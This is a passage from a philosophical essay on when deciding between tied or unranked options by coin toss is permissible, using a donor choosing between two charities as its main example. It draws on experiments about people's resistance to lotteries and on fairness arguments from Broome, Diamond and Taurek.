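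How big a loss that is depends on the decision. Chang's main examples are careers, homes and marriages, where it is plausible that people should shape who they are through what they choose. These resemble what Ullmann-Margalit calls "opting", which is making a decision that people know will transform them and that they cannot take back, so the life they rejected stays on their minds. She leaves out decisions that mainly affect other people's lives. A single gift is one of these, and whether it expresses the donor's identity matters little to the patients.

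### Does the explanation make a difference?

Boot argues that parity changes nothing about the practical problem. Boot calls a choice rationally required if the option is better, rationally indifferent if the options are equally good, and rationally permissible if the option is not worse. When two options are on a par, choosing either is permissible because neither is worse, but it is not required because neither is better, and it is not indifferent because they are not equally good. The same labels apply to options that are incomparable in Raz's sense. Boot compares the search for the right explanation to renaming an untreatable disease, which does not make it curable.

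Boot also finds a tension in Chang's work. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (2005), she says that choosing either option is rationally permissible when the two are equal, on a par, or incomparable. Two pages later she says that if options are incomparable, reason does not settle whether choosing either is permissible. Boot imagines an agent who carefully considers the merits of two options, finds neither worse overall, and takes one. It would be strange if the same reflection made the choice permissible when the options were on a par but not when they were incomparable.

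Boot seems right that the donor may toss a coin without first settling whether A and B are on a par or incomparable. This matters because the small-improvement test cannot distinguish the two. Boot's conclusion that the two relations have identical implications is less secure. Chang told Boot that parity leaves room for people to create reasons, and Boot replied that this adds nothing to what Raz says about the will. But on Raz's account the will selects an option without making it the one best supported by reasons, whereas on Chang's account committing to an option can make it the best supported. If people can create reasons in this way, the two accounts differ about what a person has most reason to do after committing, even though they agree about what was permissible beforehand.

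Boot has some reservations about this permission, because a person who takes A can justify taking an eligible option but not taking A rather than B. Boot thinks individuals can accept this, and that their arbitrary choices may even help to shape who they are. Boot is more troubled by collective decisions, because a divided public has no single identity for an arbitrary choice to express. A health ministry that tosses a coin between eye surgery and psychiatric care cannot defend the toss as self-expression, but it could still point out that both programmes are eligible and that delay would help nobody.

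Boot says that it does not matter which of two equally good options a person takes. Joshua Gert, commenting on a draft, objected that it can matter a great deal, because equally valuable things may differ in important ways. Boot responds by reserving "equally good" for options that are identical in everything relevant to the choice. Gert's point is still relevant to altruistic choices. Two clinics that would perform the same operation on the same number of people are tied in total good, but the choice between them matters enormously to the patients.

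### Why people agonise over permitted options

If either option is permissible, it is puzzling that people worry so much about which to take. Ullmann-Margalit (2007), in *Difficult Choices*, argues that under rational choice theory no choice can be difficult in principle, because when the aim is to maximise some value, only the calculation can be difficult. Yet people who have narrowed their search to two very different houses, and concluded that neither is better, rarely roll a die to decide.

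Chang takes this behaviour as evidence for her view. As Elson reconstructs her argument, people often keep deliberating after their reasons have run out. This seems rational when the options are unranked, though it would waste time if one were better or if they were equally good. Chang suggests that the best explanation is that further deliberation creates new reasons.

Elson replies that deliberation has ordinary benefits and drawbacks, which can make it worthwhile when options are ranked and not worthwhile when they are unranked. Looking for travel insurance, Elson soon found what seemed to be the best policy, kept searching for some time, and then bought that policy. The extra search made a costly mistake less likely and gave some reassurance. Similarly, a prisoner who is certain which of two ways of dealing with a guard is better, but has an hour to wait before trying it, is not irrational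 to go over the plan again. By contrast, a shopper may be unable to rank a riper bunch of bananas against a bigger one, but it would be silly to fetch a notebook and work out which to buy.

These examples show that people can have good reason to continue deliberating without creating new reasons. They do not refute Chang's claim that people sometimes create reasons, which also rests on other arguments. They do suggest that the donor's unease about a coin toss may simply come from a suspicion that they have missed something. If so, the donor should look again rather than ask what kind of person they want to be.

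Elson allows that people can change their reasons indirectly, if reasons depend on desires. Someone who reflects vividly on factory farming may come to care more about avoiding meat, and so gain a stronger reason to do so. This is an ordinary psychological process, and it can fail, since the person may instead become hardened. It is doubtful that altruistic reasons can be changed this way. Visiting A's eye clinic may make the donor keener to fund A, but it doesn't increase the patients' need for surgery.

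Yang (2025), in *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose*, explains the unease differently. Yang observes that in hard cases, reasons support each option but don't decide between them, and it seems wrong just to pick. Yang argues that there can also be a reason to choose rather than pick, and that this reason can come from the choice itself rather than from either option. Most accounts instead try to explain the wrongness of picking by how the options compare.

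This could explain why the same coin toss seems acceptable from one person and not from another. Suppose a foundation pays a trustee to use their judgement in giving money away. The trustee then has a reason to choose that has nothing to do with the merits of sight-restoring surgery. Someone deciding between the same two charities with their own money might not have that reason. Because of it, the trustee may have to study both charities, consult people who know more, and explain the decision, but it doesn't give them a reason to prefer A. If the trustee has done all this and still finds no deciding reason, anyone who insists on a choice is asking for something that nobody can provide.

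*Hard Choices and Ultimate Ends* sets out to defend the unease about arbitrary selection in hard choices, which it describes as choices between ultimate ends where a person has no overall reason to prefer one option. It concludes that arbitrary selection is impermissible if it takes the form of plumping, but legitimate if it takes the form of picking.

### When permissibility itself is vague

Philosophers who think that it is indeterminate which of two unranked options is better have to ask whether the permission to choose either is indeterminate too. Elson, who favours this explanation of unranked options, defends a permissive answer. If it is indeterminate whether A or B is best, but every other option is definitely worse, then it is indeterminate whether a donor who funds A has done the best thing. No critic can truthfully say that the donor definitely ought to have funded B. Elson compares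 the donor to someone who walks along a row of men, each a millimetre taller than the last, and has to say whether each is tall. They must switch from "no" to "yes" somewhere among the borderline cases, and nobody can fault them for where they switch.

Chang accepts that if it is indeterminate what a person should do, they may always choose arbitrarily. She thinks this counts against indeterminacy as an explanation of hard choices, because it would make hard choices too easy to resolve. This is hardly an objection for the donor, since a choice may be easy to resolve and still have serious consequences.

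The philosopher Adam Bales shows that the permissive answer needs more care. He starts from views that allow borderline cases of permissibility. Tom Dougherty, for example, holds that you may save a friend rather than a few strangers, but not rather than a great many. For some numbers in between, it is indeterminate whether you may save the friend. Under a rule that Bales attributes to Robert Williams, if no option is definitely permissible, you may choose any option that is permissible on some acceptable way of making the vague terms precise.

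The two weighings used earlier can illustrate the problem Bales finds. Suppose they are the only acceptable ways of making "does more good" precise, and that a gift is permissible on a weighing if it scores highest on that weighing. Suppose also that there are two more charities, C and D.

| Gift | First weighing | Second weighing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 9 |
| C | 9 | 8 |
| D | 5 | 9 |

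Williams's rule permits D, because D shares the top score on the second weighing. But B does as well as D on that weighing and better on the first, so there is no reason to choose D over B. Bales concludes that no one should choose an option if another is at least as good on every weighing and better on at least one. He makes the same objection to a view he finds in Susanna Rinard's work, that there is no fact about whether a borderline-permissible option is worth choosing. In D's case there is a fact, because the donor should not choose it.

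Gift C is not the best on either weighing, so it is impermissible on both. Yet it comes a close second on each, while A and B each do much worse on one. Bales leaves open whether such a compromise can be worth choosing and offers a rule for each answer. One rule permits only gifts that are best on some weighing and that no other gift beats in the way B beats D, which leaves A and B. The other adds up each gift's scores and selects the highest total, which is C with 17 points, compared with 15 each for A and B and 14 for D.

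The second rule would make coin tosses very rare. Totals rank every pair, so only an exact tie would leave the donor free to choose either option, and a small improvement to A would settle the choice between A and B. The rule also has the same weakness as averaging the scores, because it needs a reason to give the two weighings equal importance. The simplest permissive rule avoids both extremes by excluding D and allowing A, B and C. I would not be surprised if a donor chose C, though, and it is worth checking for a good compromise before tossing a coin between two lopsided options.

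### What may enter the toss

A coin can only select from the options that the donor assigns to it, so it cannot make a bad option acceptable. Bales's case rules out D, and Bradley's main example shows another mistake. Suppose you cannot rank a scuba holiday against a safari, and adding $50 to either does not change this. If all four packages are available, only the two with the money are permissible. You should not toss a coin between the scuba holiday with $50 and the plain safari, even though you cannot rank them, because the safari with $50 is better than the plain safari.

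The donor could easily overlook a better option when setting up the toss. Suppose a sponsor will double any gift to B that arrives through its website. An ordinary gift to B may still be unranked with a gift to A, but it is worse than the doubled gift, so it has no place in the toss. An option belongs in the toss only if nothing else the donor could do is better, including options outside the toss.

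Reasons that have nothing to do with the amount of good, such as a promise to B, can also settle the choice before the toss. If the money came from an aunt who left it for eye patients, the donor has no right to give it to B on the toss of a coin. Friendship and family ties may count too, as Dougherty's example of the friend suggests. The donor's own interests may count in a weaker way. If funding B saves the donor a £20 bank charge, the donor may choose B for that reason. But on Pummer's account, a cost to oneself can make a choice permissible without making it morally required, so the donor may still fund A.

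A slight reason, such as a few more operations or a casual commitment, decides between tied charities but may not decide between unranked ones. If a donor half-seriously told a friend at one of the charities that "you might get something from me this year", the remark could decide between two identical clinics but leave the donor free to choose between sight and relief from depression. A solemn promise would decide in both cases. Earlier choices can also limit when a coin toss is permissible, but those limits apply over a series of decisions.

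### Finding out before tossing

Sometimes the donor lacks a deciding reason only because they have not looked for one. Suppose a gift to B would save 100 lives, and a gift to A would save either 110 or 90, with equal probability. Each charity would save 100 lives on average, so a coin toss between them would too. That is five fewer than the average of 105 if the donor first found out how many lives A would save and then chose the better charity.

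Now suppose the donor can find out whether A would save 110 lives or 90. Half the time they learn that it would save 110, and they fund A. The other half they learn that it would save 90, and they fund B, which saves 100. This saves 105 lives on average, five more than the donor would expect to save by tossing a coin. If the donor already knows that both gifts save 100, finding out more wouldn't save any more lives, so they lose nothing by tossing a coin.

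| What the donor knows about A | Fund A | Fund B | Toss a coin | Find out first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It saves 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% chance of 110, 50% of 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 105 |
| 60% chance of 110, 40% of 90 | 102 | 100 | 101 | 106 |

In the last row, the donor is unsure which charity is better but has some evidence in favour of A. Uncertainty alone does not make two gifts tied, so a toss is a mistake here even if there is no time to investigate. Funding A saves one more life in expectation than tossing a coin would.

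Imperfect information can still be valuable. Say the chances are even that charity A will save ten more lives than B or ten fewer, and an evaluator correctly identifies the better charity 80% of the time. If A is better, following the evaluator gains eight lives on average compared with always funding B. If A is worse, it loses two. The average gain is three, so the donor can expect to save 103 lives instead of 100. A hunch that was right 60% of the time would raise the figure to 101. A donor with hunches that good should therefore follow them rather than a coin, though people usually can't tell how good their hunches are.

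The gain from more information has to exceed the resources spent getting it. Elson argues that avocados are worth inspecting more carefully than bananas, mainly because they are more likely to be bad, not because much more is at stake. Similarly, the donor should investigate where there is a real chance of discovering a large difference. If A is equally likely to save one life more or one fewer than B, finding out which saves only half a life on average. The physicist Edward Fredkin noticed that people tend to do the opposite, finding it harder to decide the more equally attractive two options seem, although the decision matters less.

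Fredkin's observation holds for options that are nearly tied. Unranked options can differ a great deal and still be hard to decide between, which makes the value of further research harder to judge. If A and B are unranked because sight and relief from depression are such different goods, they may remain unranked even with more precise figures about operations. But research could also show that A's results are so much better than the donor believed that A is better on both weighings. Elson adds that if the comparison between the options is indeterminate, it can also be indeterminate whether more deliberation is worthwhile. There may then be no exact point at which the donor ought to stop.

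In some cases it is still clear whether to seek more information before choosing. Reading a published evaluation for an hour is worthwhile if it would save five more lives in expectation, and a donor who tosses a coin to avoid reading it shows what Sen calls valuational laziness. But if the evaluation will not appear until January and the money can't help anyone after December, waiting would lose 100 expected lives for the chance to gain five.

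## Why do people resist deciding by coin toss, and what do tosses do for them?

Many people reject a coin toss even when they accept that neither side has the stronger case. *Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) provides the most detailed evidence, from ten experiments with students in the Netherlands.

In the main scenario, a hospital has one free place in intensive care and two patients who both need it to survive. The patients are a 32-year-old man who caused the car crash that injured them both and a 69-year-old woman who had the right of way. One doctor would save the woman because she was not at fault. Another would save the man because he has longer to live. A third thinks the two arguments are equally strong.

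In the first experiment, 36 of 61 students (59%) agreed with the third doctor. Another 58 students read that the third doctor therefore recommended tossing a coin. When asked what the hospital should do, only 10 (17%) chose the coin. Keren and Teigen repeated the comparison with other wording and other decisions.

| Decision | Called the two sides equal | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care: most appropriate action | 59% | 17% |
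| Intensive care: fairest action | 76% | 36% |
| One kidney, two patients | 53% | 26% |
| Order of two authors' names | 42% | 30% |
| Theatre or concert | 42% | 52% |

Different students answered the two questions, so the researchers never saw anyone call the arguments equal and then turn down the coin. But if the two groups in the first experiment were alike, at least four in ten of the second group must have turned down the coin while privately considering the arguments equal.

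The gap was large for the medical decisions but too small to distinguish from chance for the other two. Keren and Teigen conclude that people resist a coin most when the stakes are high. But the cases also differ in that two friends choosing an evening out can both agree to the toss, unlike two unconscious patients. Lowering the stakes within the hospital scenario made no difference. When both patients could be treated, one in a new unit with an 80% chance of survival and the other in an old unit with a 40% chance, 29% of students chose the coin, compared with 31% when only one patient could be treated.

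The resistance extends beyond students. Keren and Teigen cite a Swiss survey in which only 26% of a large representative sample found a lottery acceptable for deciding where to store nuclear waste.

### Which objections justify refusing the coin?

Some people may refuse to toss a coin because they think one option is better. In the kidney scenario, John is 50 and has a 75% chance of a successful transplant, while Robert is 57 and has an 85% chance. Someone who cares only about expected years of life can rank the two patients. Robert's chance is about 13% higher than John's (85/75), so John comes out ahead if a successful transplant would give him over 13% more years than it would give Robert. Almost half of the students asked to judge the arguments preferred one side, so they had no reason to want a coin toss.

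Others may hope that a deciding reason will turn up. To test this, Keren and Teigen told some students that the two doctors would not change their minds, and support for the coin rose from 23% to 48%. It rose from 23% to 40% when the third doctor asked whether anyone had a better idea. Hope of a better answer therefore seems to account for some of the resistance. That hope can also justify refusing to toss a coin, if there is time to look for a better answer and a fair chance of finding one. The patients in the scenario had no time, but a donor deciding in June might have enough.

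In another version, Keren and Teigen replaced the young man and the old woman with two middle-aged women and gave students no reason to favour either. Students who saw only one version rated the coin's acceptability at about 3 out of 10, whichever version it was. The ratings differed once students had seen both. Those who saw the two women second rated the coin 5.5, and those who saw the man and the woman second rated it 1.7. So students who could compare the cases found the coin much more acceptable for something like a tie than for a conflict between different reasons, which matches Ruth Chang's view that coins are for ties. These ratings show what people find acceptable, but the arguments for letting a donor toss a coin between unranked charities don't depend on its popularity.

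Accountability gives some people a better reason than others to resist coin tosses. Keren and Teigen mention a Michigan judge who flipped a coin to decide where two girls in a custody dispute would spend Christmas, and whom the state's supreme court reprimanded for damaging public trust. A New York judge was censured for tossing a coin between 20 and 30 days in jail, when a sentence of 25 days was presumably available. Judges owe the people before them a reasoned decision, while donors spending their own money have no comparable duty.

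Keren and Teigen also suggest that people dislike giving up control and associate coins with gambling. Neither reason justifies refusing a toss, because keeping control helps the patients only if it leads to a better choice, and a coin is no less random for being used in casinos. Still, the coin's image matters a lot. In one experiment, 30% of students chose the third option when it was to toss a coin, 67% when it was to "use a random device", and 78% when it was to give both patients an equal chance. Yet when Keren and Teigen asked other students to rank four ways of leaving the decision to chance, including a blind draw of names by a nurse, the coin came first for both fairness and randomness.

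Flipping a coin over a dying patient may look callous. If so, the remedy is for the doctor to draw lots in a more dignified way, rather than to invent a preference.

People view a coin toss more favorably when they distrust the person who would otherwise decide. Students rated it 3.7 out of 10 on average in a version of the kidney scenario, but 5.5 if the doctor was distantly related to one of the patients. Such distrust is a good reason to prefer a coin, for donors as well as doctors.

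Keren and Teigen explain this pattern by distinguishing equal chances, which a coin provides, from a fair procedure, which people expect to involve reasons. They also report an unpublished experiment in which a doctor tosses a coin between two treatments for a single cancer patient. People disliked that toss too, although there was no second patient to treat unfairly, so the resistance is partly an objection to deciding without reasons. They quote the philosopher Jon Elster, who says that we prefer "the rituals of reason" to accepting reason's limits. They conclude that tossing a coin would have been the most sensible choice in both medical scenarios. That is right for anyone who really finds the arguments equal or unrankable, since delay would kill both patients in the intensive care case.

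### What happened when people tossed a coin over their own lives

We learn little from hypothetical patients about what a toss does for the person who makes it. In 2013 the economist Steven Levitt set up a website for people struggling with a decision. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt 2020) describes how visitors picked a question such as "Should I quit my job?", said how likely they were to make the change, and watched a virtual coin land. Heads usually meant making the change within two months, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least that long. The site recorded 22,511 usable tosses, and Levitt surveyed the participants two and six months later.

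The toss influenced people's decisions but didn't determine them. After two months, 63% of those who replied had followed the result, compared with the 50% expected by chance. People who got heads were 25 percentage points more likely to have made the change than people who got tails. The difference was 36 points for minor decisions, such as whether to go on a diet, and 11 points for important ones. It was only 6 points for quitting a job.

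Levitt also asked people to rate their happiness on a ten-point scale. Those who had made a change were happier, but they may have differed from the others to begin with. The coin offers a fairer comparison, because chance alone determined who got heads. Levitt compared everyone who got heads with everyone who got tails, whether or not they had followed the coin, and divided the difference in average happiness by the difference in the share who had made a change.

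For important decisions, people who got heads were about 0.24 points happier after six months than people who got tails, and were 11.2 percentage points more likely to have made a change. Dividing 0.24 by 0.112 gives a gain of about 2.15 points for those who changed because of the coin. At two months the estimated gain was much smaller and could have been zero. For minor decisions, there was no clear effect on happiness at either point.

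A gain of two points is very large, and the estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 0.9 to 3.4. For quitting a job, the estimate is 5.2 points, over half the scale. The method also assumes that the coin affects happiness only by changing what people do. If getting heads also cheered people up directly, or getting tails discouraged them, dividing by 0.112 would magnify that effect about nine times. It is reasonable to believe that the changes did people some good on average, but not to rely on the size of the gain.

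Another limitation is that the participants selected themselves. They were mostly young, male and highly educated, many were fans of Levitt's *Freakonomics* books and podcast, and all were willing to toss a coin over decisions in their own lives. Levitt accepts that a random sample of the public would have followed the coin less. Self-selection does not bias the comparison between heads and tails, because the coin divided the volunteers at random, but the gain in happiness may not extend to people who would never use such a website.

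Participants also chose whether to answer the later surveys. About 30% had named a friend or relative who could report on them, and Levitt's working paper of the same title (2016) uses those reports to check who failed to reply. At two months, about 86% of those who had followed the coin completed the survey, compared with 80% of those who had not. The published figures therefore probably overstate how often people followed the coin.

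If the participants' options had been tied, which one they took should not have affected their happiness. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. Many participants' indecision apparently reflected reluctance to act on the better option. So when people say they are torn, that is poor evidence that their options are tied.

Levitt measured the choosers' own happiness, so his results don't show that donors do more good by tossing coins. He also left choices between two new courses of action, such as two colleges, out of the happiness analysis because the options differed from person to person. Choosing between funding A and funding B is a choice of that kind. His question closest to altruism was "Should I start volunteering?" Heads made people 30 percentage points more likely to start within two months but had no clear effect on their happiness, and Levitt did not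 measure what the volunteering achieved. A toss can still help a donor overcome inertia, which matters if the money would otherwise lapse.

### Does a toss stop people looking for information?

Many people who toss a coin do not intend to obey it. Douneva, Jaffé and Greifeneder, psychologists at the University of Basel, studied the coin as a prompt for people's own decisions in *Toss and Turn or Toss and Stop?*. In five online experiments with 997 participants in total, they asked people for a preliminary decision, showed some of them a coin toss they were free to ignore, and then offered everyone more information.

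In the first experiment, 163 people decided whether to renew a store manager's contract. Without a coin, 91% wanted to know more before making a final decision, compared with 77% when the coin agreed with their preliminary decision and 69% when it disagreed. Two repetitions gave weaker results, but the effect held when the researchers combined all three experiments.

Another experiment closely resembles the donor's situation. The researchers gave 272 people in the United States a real donation of ten pence to award to one of two medical charities. Participants had not heard of either charity or the disease it dealt with. They made a preliminary choice knowing only each charity's name, founding year and city. Those who then saw a coin toss rated their need for further information at 14.6 on a combined scale from 2 to 20, while the others rated theirs at 16.6. About 73% kept their first choice,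 and the coin toss had no detectable effect on that share.

Douneva and colleagues see this effect as a possible remedy for people who keep gathering information and never decide. In the charity experiment, though, it is hard to see why wanting less information was an improvement. The participants knew almost nothing about what either charity did, and a coin toss gives no information about whether a charity is effective. If a toss makes donors feel ready to decide before they have read an easily available evaluation, it encourages the laziness that Sen warns about. It would help a donor who has already read everything useful and can't stop searching.

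The toss reliably changed how much information people said they needed, but it may have had little effect on how much they looked up. People who saw a coin spent an average of 80 seconds on the charities' websites, compared with 96 seconds for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the other experiments, the differences in how much information people looked at could also easily be due to chance.

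### Does the reaction to a toss reveal a preference?

People are often advised to toss a coin and notice whether the result pleases them. In *Catalyzing decisions*, Jaffé, Reutner and Greifeneder (2019) suggest this could work because people imagine actually getting the option the coin points to, which strengthens their feelings about it. Two studies supported the idea that using a random aid leads to stronger feelings.

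Stronger feelings could still be misleading, so *This outcome feels right!* (Jaffé and Greifeneder, 2021) tested whether such feelings match preferences people had stated earlier. Participants rated 50 art posters. Weeks later, they chose between pairs of posters they had rated about one point apart. Before choosing, half of them saw which poster in each pair a coin toss recommended and rated how right or wrong that felt on a scale from 1 to 7.

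The reactions matched the earlier ratings. In the larger of the two main studies, with 114 participants, the recommendation felt 1.6 points more right when the coin picked the poster they had liked better. In a second study, with 63 participants and abstract art, the difference was 1.4 points.

But the coin did not help people choose the poster they had liked better. In the larger study, they chose it about 72% of the time with a coin and 74% without one. People could evidently consult their preferences just as well without a toss. The participants were never really stuck, though, and a coin might do more for someone who cannot find any preference.

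Suppose the coin selects charity A and the donor is disappointed. If the donor then funds B, they are acting on something they have discovered in B's favour rather than on the toss. This may be a hunch that B does more good, or merely a liking for B. If it is only a liking, the charities can still be tied or unranked by altruistic reasons, and the donor has used a personal preference instead of the coin to choose between them.

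Disappointment can also be a misleading sign. A donor who gives up one of two very different goods may feel its loss whichever way the coin lands. The donor can check by imagining the opposite result. If losing A would hurt as much as losing B, the disappointment is not evidence of a preference, and the donor has no reason to overturn the toss.

### When people choose chance

Some people are willing to let chance decide. Keren and Teigen describe an earlier experiment in which participants imagined being the trustee of an estate who had to give an antique piano to one of two sisters. 63% preferred that someone else toss a coin, and 29% preferred to decide themselves. Having someone else toss the coin spares the trustee some of the responsibility, which may be why this toss was much more popular than the ones in the hospital.

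Economists have looked for the same willingness in choices with real rewards. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017), Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked people the same questions about gambles several times in a row, after warning them that the questions would repeat. A large majority varied their answers. They can hardly have forgotten their previous answers, so many were probably varying them on purpose. *Flipping a Coin* (2018), by Nadja Dwenger, Dorothea Kübler and Georg Weizsäcker, reports evidence of deliberate randomising in the laboratory and among applicants to German universities.

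Neither pattern shows whether people were indifferent or had no ranking, because either would make them willing to randomise. Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl, in *Revealed Preferences under Uncertainty* (2019), came closer to separating the two with a design resembling the small improvement test. People chose between a gamble with known odds and one with unknown odds, or left the choice to a chance device, while the terms of the comparison improved step by step. Someone who is exactly indifferent at one step should have a preference at the next, and so should use the device at most once, but many people used it repeatedly.

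That rules out simple indifference for those people, but they may still have had a complete ranking, with the toss at the top. They may have liked the mixture for its own sake, for example because it protected them in case the unknown odds turned out to be bad. A donor who tosses a coin because A and B are unranked has no such preference for tossing.

### Drawing lots for research grants

Research funders face the donor's problem every year, when they receive more good applications than they can pay for and cannot reliably rank the ones near the cut-off. The Swiss National Science Foundation lets its panels draw lots in this situation. Rachel Heyard and colleagues set out a method for this in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2022). A statistical model turns the reviewers' scores into an estimated rank for each application, with a margin of uncertainty.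 The panel funds applications clearly above the funding line, rejects those clearly below it, and draws lots only among those whose margin of uncertainty overlaps the line.

The funder thus relies on reasons as long as they separate the applications. After that, it mostly just doesn't know which of the remaining applications is better. If the reviewers were unbiased, always funding the application with the slightly higher estimate would do a little better on average. A draw gives up that small advantage but prevents a panel from favouring familiar names in close calls.

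## When different people could be helped, is a lottery owed to them?

A rescuer has one dose of a medicine, and two people, Ann and Bill, will each die without it. Half a dose would save neither. They are equally ill and would benefit equally, and the rescuer has no connection with either. Most people would call this a tie, so as far as the amount of good goes, the rescuer may save either one. But the person who doesn't get the dose dies, whereas a packet left on a supermarket shelf loses nothing. That might restrict how the rescuer may choose between Ann and Bill, even if it is permissible to save either.

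Some hold that the rescuer may simply pick, for instance by treating whoever is nearer. Others hold that the rescuer may toss a coin, which is compatible with the first view if a coin is one acceptable method among several. A third view is that the rescuer must toss a coin, so that a rescuer who just hands Ann the dose wrongs Bill. Tim Henning, whom Piller quotes in *Treating Broome Fairly*, calls this the Lottery Requirement. Henning doubts it but acknowledges that many writers in ethics, welfare economics and political science accept it. Most of the students in Keren and Teigen's hospital experiments did not want a coin, but that leaves open whether the patients had a right to one.

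### Broome's account of fairness

The best-known argument for the third view is in *Selecting people randomly* (Broome, 1984), which asks when fairness requires a random choice and finds utilitarian answers inadequate. Broome's theory starts from claims. You have a claim to something if someone has a duty to you to provide it, as parents have a duty to their children to pay attention to them. Needing something is not enough to give you a claim to it. In Piller's example, someone who needs an onion for dinner may have a claim on a neighbour they have helped in the past, but hardly anyone else owes them an onion.

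According to Broome, fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims call for equal treatment. Since this only compares people with one another, giving the dose to neither Ann nor Bill would be perfectly fair, even though both would die. It would still be terribly wrong, because it would violate Broome's separate requirement to satisfy claims.

| What the rescuer does | Equal outcomes? | Equal chances? | Does someone live? |
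|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds the dose | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tosses a coin | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the dose to Ann | No | No | Yes |

Tossing a coin does as well as giving the dose to Ann in two of the table's three columns, and better in the third. If Ann and Bill have equal claims on the rescuer, and a toss has no drawbacks, the rescuer has a reason to toss and no reason not to. But the rescuer would have a reason to skip a lottery that took an hour while both patients got worse.

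Broome thinks a lottery is right between equal claims only when the benefit is large enough to justify an unequal outcome, as saving a life clearly is. Piller contrasts this with two children who want different outings on a Sunday afternoon, and who would both rather stay at home than see the other win a draw. Broome's theory gives the children's view some support, although many parents would toss the coin anyway.

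### Diamond's example

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a similar case to challenge John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism. One of Harsanyi's assumptions was that choices on behalf of society should follow expected utility theory, which values a gamble by averaging the values of its possible results.

*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) puts the example in numbers. The first policy gives one person a utility of 1 and the other 0, and the second does the reverse. Choosing the first policy outright produces a total utility of 1. A lottery with even odds gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, which also adds up to 1. A utilitarian who gives both people equal weight is therefore indifferent between the first policy and the lottery. Diamond thought the lottery was better because it is fairer.

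If Diamond is right, either society's choices need not follow expected utility theory, or the numbers assigned to the outcomes leave something out. The second answer seems more natural. "Bill dies after a fair toss" and "Bill dies because the rescuer felt like saving Ann" describe different outcomes, and a rescuer who cares about the difference can prefer the toss without breaking any rule of the theory. But if we can add whatever we like to the description of an outcome, the theory no longer rules out very much.

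### Does a chance do the loser any good?

Suppose the rescuer tosses the coin and Bill loses. He dies, just as he would have if the rescuer had given Ann the dose without a toss. Having had a 50% chance does not make him any better off. Henning and Peter Stone both object on these grounds to the idea that a chance of a good can substitute for the good itself.

The objection works against the idea that a lottery divides the dose by giving each patient half of it as a chance. Piller points out that once a cake has been divided, none is left to hand out, but after Ann and Bill have received their equal chances, the whole dose remains and one of them gets all of it.

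Piller argues that Broome never relied on this idea, and reads him as saying that a toss partly satisfies the demand of fairness, not Bill's claim to the medicine. Broome's wording is less clear, since he says that a lottery helps only if a chance counts as "a surrogate satisfaction" of the person's claim. But the position Piller attributes to him is easier to defend. Someone who votes for the losing side gets nothing from having voted, but would still have a complaint if officials had turned them away from the polling station. Similarly, Bill can complain if the rescuer ignored him, even though paying attention to him would not have saved his life. This does not settle whether he can also ask for a second toss.

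So fairness is probably a modest consideration compared with survival. A toss matters because of how the rescuer treats Bill, and it would be strange if that mattered as much as saving another life.

### Unequal claims and small extras

*Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (Sharadin, 2016) explains that when people have claims of different strengths to a good that cannot be divided, Broome recommends a weighted lottery, in which a stronger claim gets a better chance. Brad Hooker finds this very implausible. Suppose you need a medicine to save your life and I need it to save my little finger, and that a life matters a thousand times as much. Hooker asks why anyone should run even a one-in-a-thousand risk that I get the medicine.

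Piller replies that Broome's theory doesn't require this. A weighted lottery is partly fair because it gives everyone some chance, but the result may be very unfair if a much weaker claim wins. When one claim is much stronger, it is fairer just to satisfy it. In Piller's example, two people have finished a job early, but only one can go home. If one did most of the work, that person should go, but if one did only slightly more, a lottery at nearly even odds seems right. Broome likewise finds it implausible that someone who is "slightly – even minutely – less needy" should have no chance at all.

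So a slight difference in the amount of good would break a tie, but it may not be enough to remove the need for a coin toss. In Frances Kamm's sore throat case, a rescuer can either save Ann, or save Bill and also cure a third person's sore throat. The second option does slightly more good, but Bourguignon and Mossé argue in *How to Count Sore Throats* that the rescuer should still toss a coin, because otherwise Ann would have to give up a 50% chance of living for the sake of a sore throat.

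Suppose saving a life is worth 1, curing the sore throat is worth *e*, and the fairness of a coin toss is worth *f*. Saving Bill without a toss is worth 1 + *e*. A toss brings the cure only half the time, so it is worth 1 + *e*/2 + *f*. The toss is therefore better if *f* is more than half of *e*. On this formula, enough sore throats would justify saving Bill without a toss. Bourguignon and Mossé deny that any number of sore throats could outweigh Ann's chance, so they cannot simply be adding fairness to the other goods.

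Either way, the sore throat case qualifies the rule that an option belongs in a toss only if no available option is better. Saving Ann does slightly less good than saving Bill, but it can still belong in the toss because Ann has a claim. By contrast, nobody has a claim to keep the ordinary gift to charity B in the toss when the doubled gift is available, because the ordinary gift helps nobody whom the doubled gift would leave out.

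### One person or five

In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), John Taurek suggests tossing a coin in a case where most people would reject it. As Lawlor describes the case in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, David needs all of a scarce drug to survive, while five other people need only a fifth of it each. A coin toss gives all six a 50% chance of survival, whereas giving the drug to the five would save them for certain and leave David no chance. Taurek says only that this is what he himself might do, but other philosophers have turned his suggestion into a duty. Ben Bradley, in *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, finds in Taurek the principle that a rescuer must give each person the greatest chance of survival that everyone else can have too. Unlike Broome's idea of perfect fairness, this principle rules out letting all six die, because a 50% chance for everyone is greater than none.

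Taurek denies that five deaths are a worse outcome than one. Each death would be a worse outcome for the person who dies, but nobody suffers five deaths. Taurek would save five valuable objects rather than one, but he thinks it is a mistake to value people in that way. He says his view would be the same if the choice were between one person and fifty.

Taurek also argues from what the people in danger would be permitted to do for themselves. In the version that Parfit (1978) summarises in *Innumerate ethics*, we can save either the life of one stranger, X, or the arm of another, Y. If the choice were Y's, he would be permitted to save his own arm. Taurek assumes that our duties are the same as Y's, so we cannot be required to save X either. Parfit asks whether some difference between us and Y could explain why we have a duty that Y does not. Pummer's distinction suggests one, since losing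 his own arm gives Y a permitting reason that we don't have.

Taurek's first argument is harder to answer, because no one experiences the combined suffering of several people. But that doesn't show that a rescuer is wrong to count people. A doctor can choose to treat two patients rather than one without thinking that anybody is twice as ill.

### Are the outcomes tied or unranked?

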